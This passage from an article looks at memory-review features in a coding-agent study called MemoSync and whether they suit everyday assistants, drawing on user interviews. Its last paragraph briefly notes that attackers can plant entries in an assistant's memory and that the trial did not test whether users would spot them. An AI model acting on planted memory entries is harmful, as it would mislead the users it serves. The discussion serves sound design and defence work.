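Removing all the confirmations would take away the feature that made people look. But asking someone to approve a preference they just stated tells them almost nothing new, while asking about a rule the system has inferred, or has rewritten for another project, can reveal a mistake. A system could save stated preferences without asking and confirm the rest, provided it can tell them apart. The researchers warn that current models are poor at judging which changes matter, and that this is partly why MemoSync asked so often.

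### From coding agents to everyday assistants

Developers have unusually good reasons to check an agent's memory. A bad entry can break their program, and they can often confirm that it did by running the code. Someone asking for a birthday message usually has less at stake and no similar way to test the reply.

The entries also differ. Many in MemoSync are rules, so the main question is whether the agent followed them. A personal fact such as "is having fertility treatment" isn't an instruction, and the user is more likely to ask why the assistant brought it up. The agent did well in the trial if it applied what people wanted it to remember, whereas in everyday use it often does well by not using a memory. The audit's finding that an entry shaped the result would help here, but only if the user looked at it.

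Reviewing memory before every turn would also be excessive in a chat. Half a minute of review is reasonable when a coding agent may work for several minutes and change many files after one prompt, but not when an assistant can answer a question about pasta in seconds. Everyday products would have to reserve such reviews for sensitive entries or for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

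People other than programmers also want some of what MemoSync offers. Five of the 12 disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed said they wanted a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer came from. But one participant, who used an assistant without an account and explained their needs again each time, said more control would help only if they could trust AI with the information.

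Some ordinary users already try to monitor an assistant's memory. In *What should AI forget?*, one participant would first ask the assistant what it remembered and then compare the answer with the memory page. Another suggested opening a new chat and asking about two earlier conversations, one that the system had said it would keep out of memory and one that it hadn't. These tests are sensible, but they take effort and depend on what the assistant happens to recall. *What should AI forget?* recommends a record of what was saved or blocked, and why, based on the system's operations rather than the model's account of them. MemoSync's history of each entry is similar, though nobody has tested such a history in an everyday assistant.

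Attackers can plant entries in an assistant's memory. The MemoSync trial included no planted entries, so it can't show whether people who regularly see what the assistant has stored would spot one.
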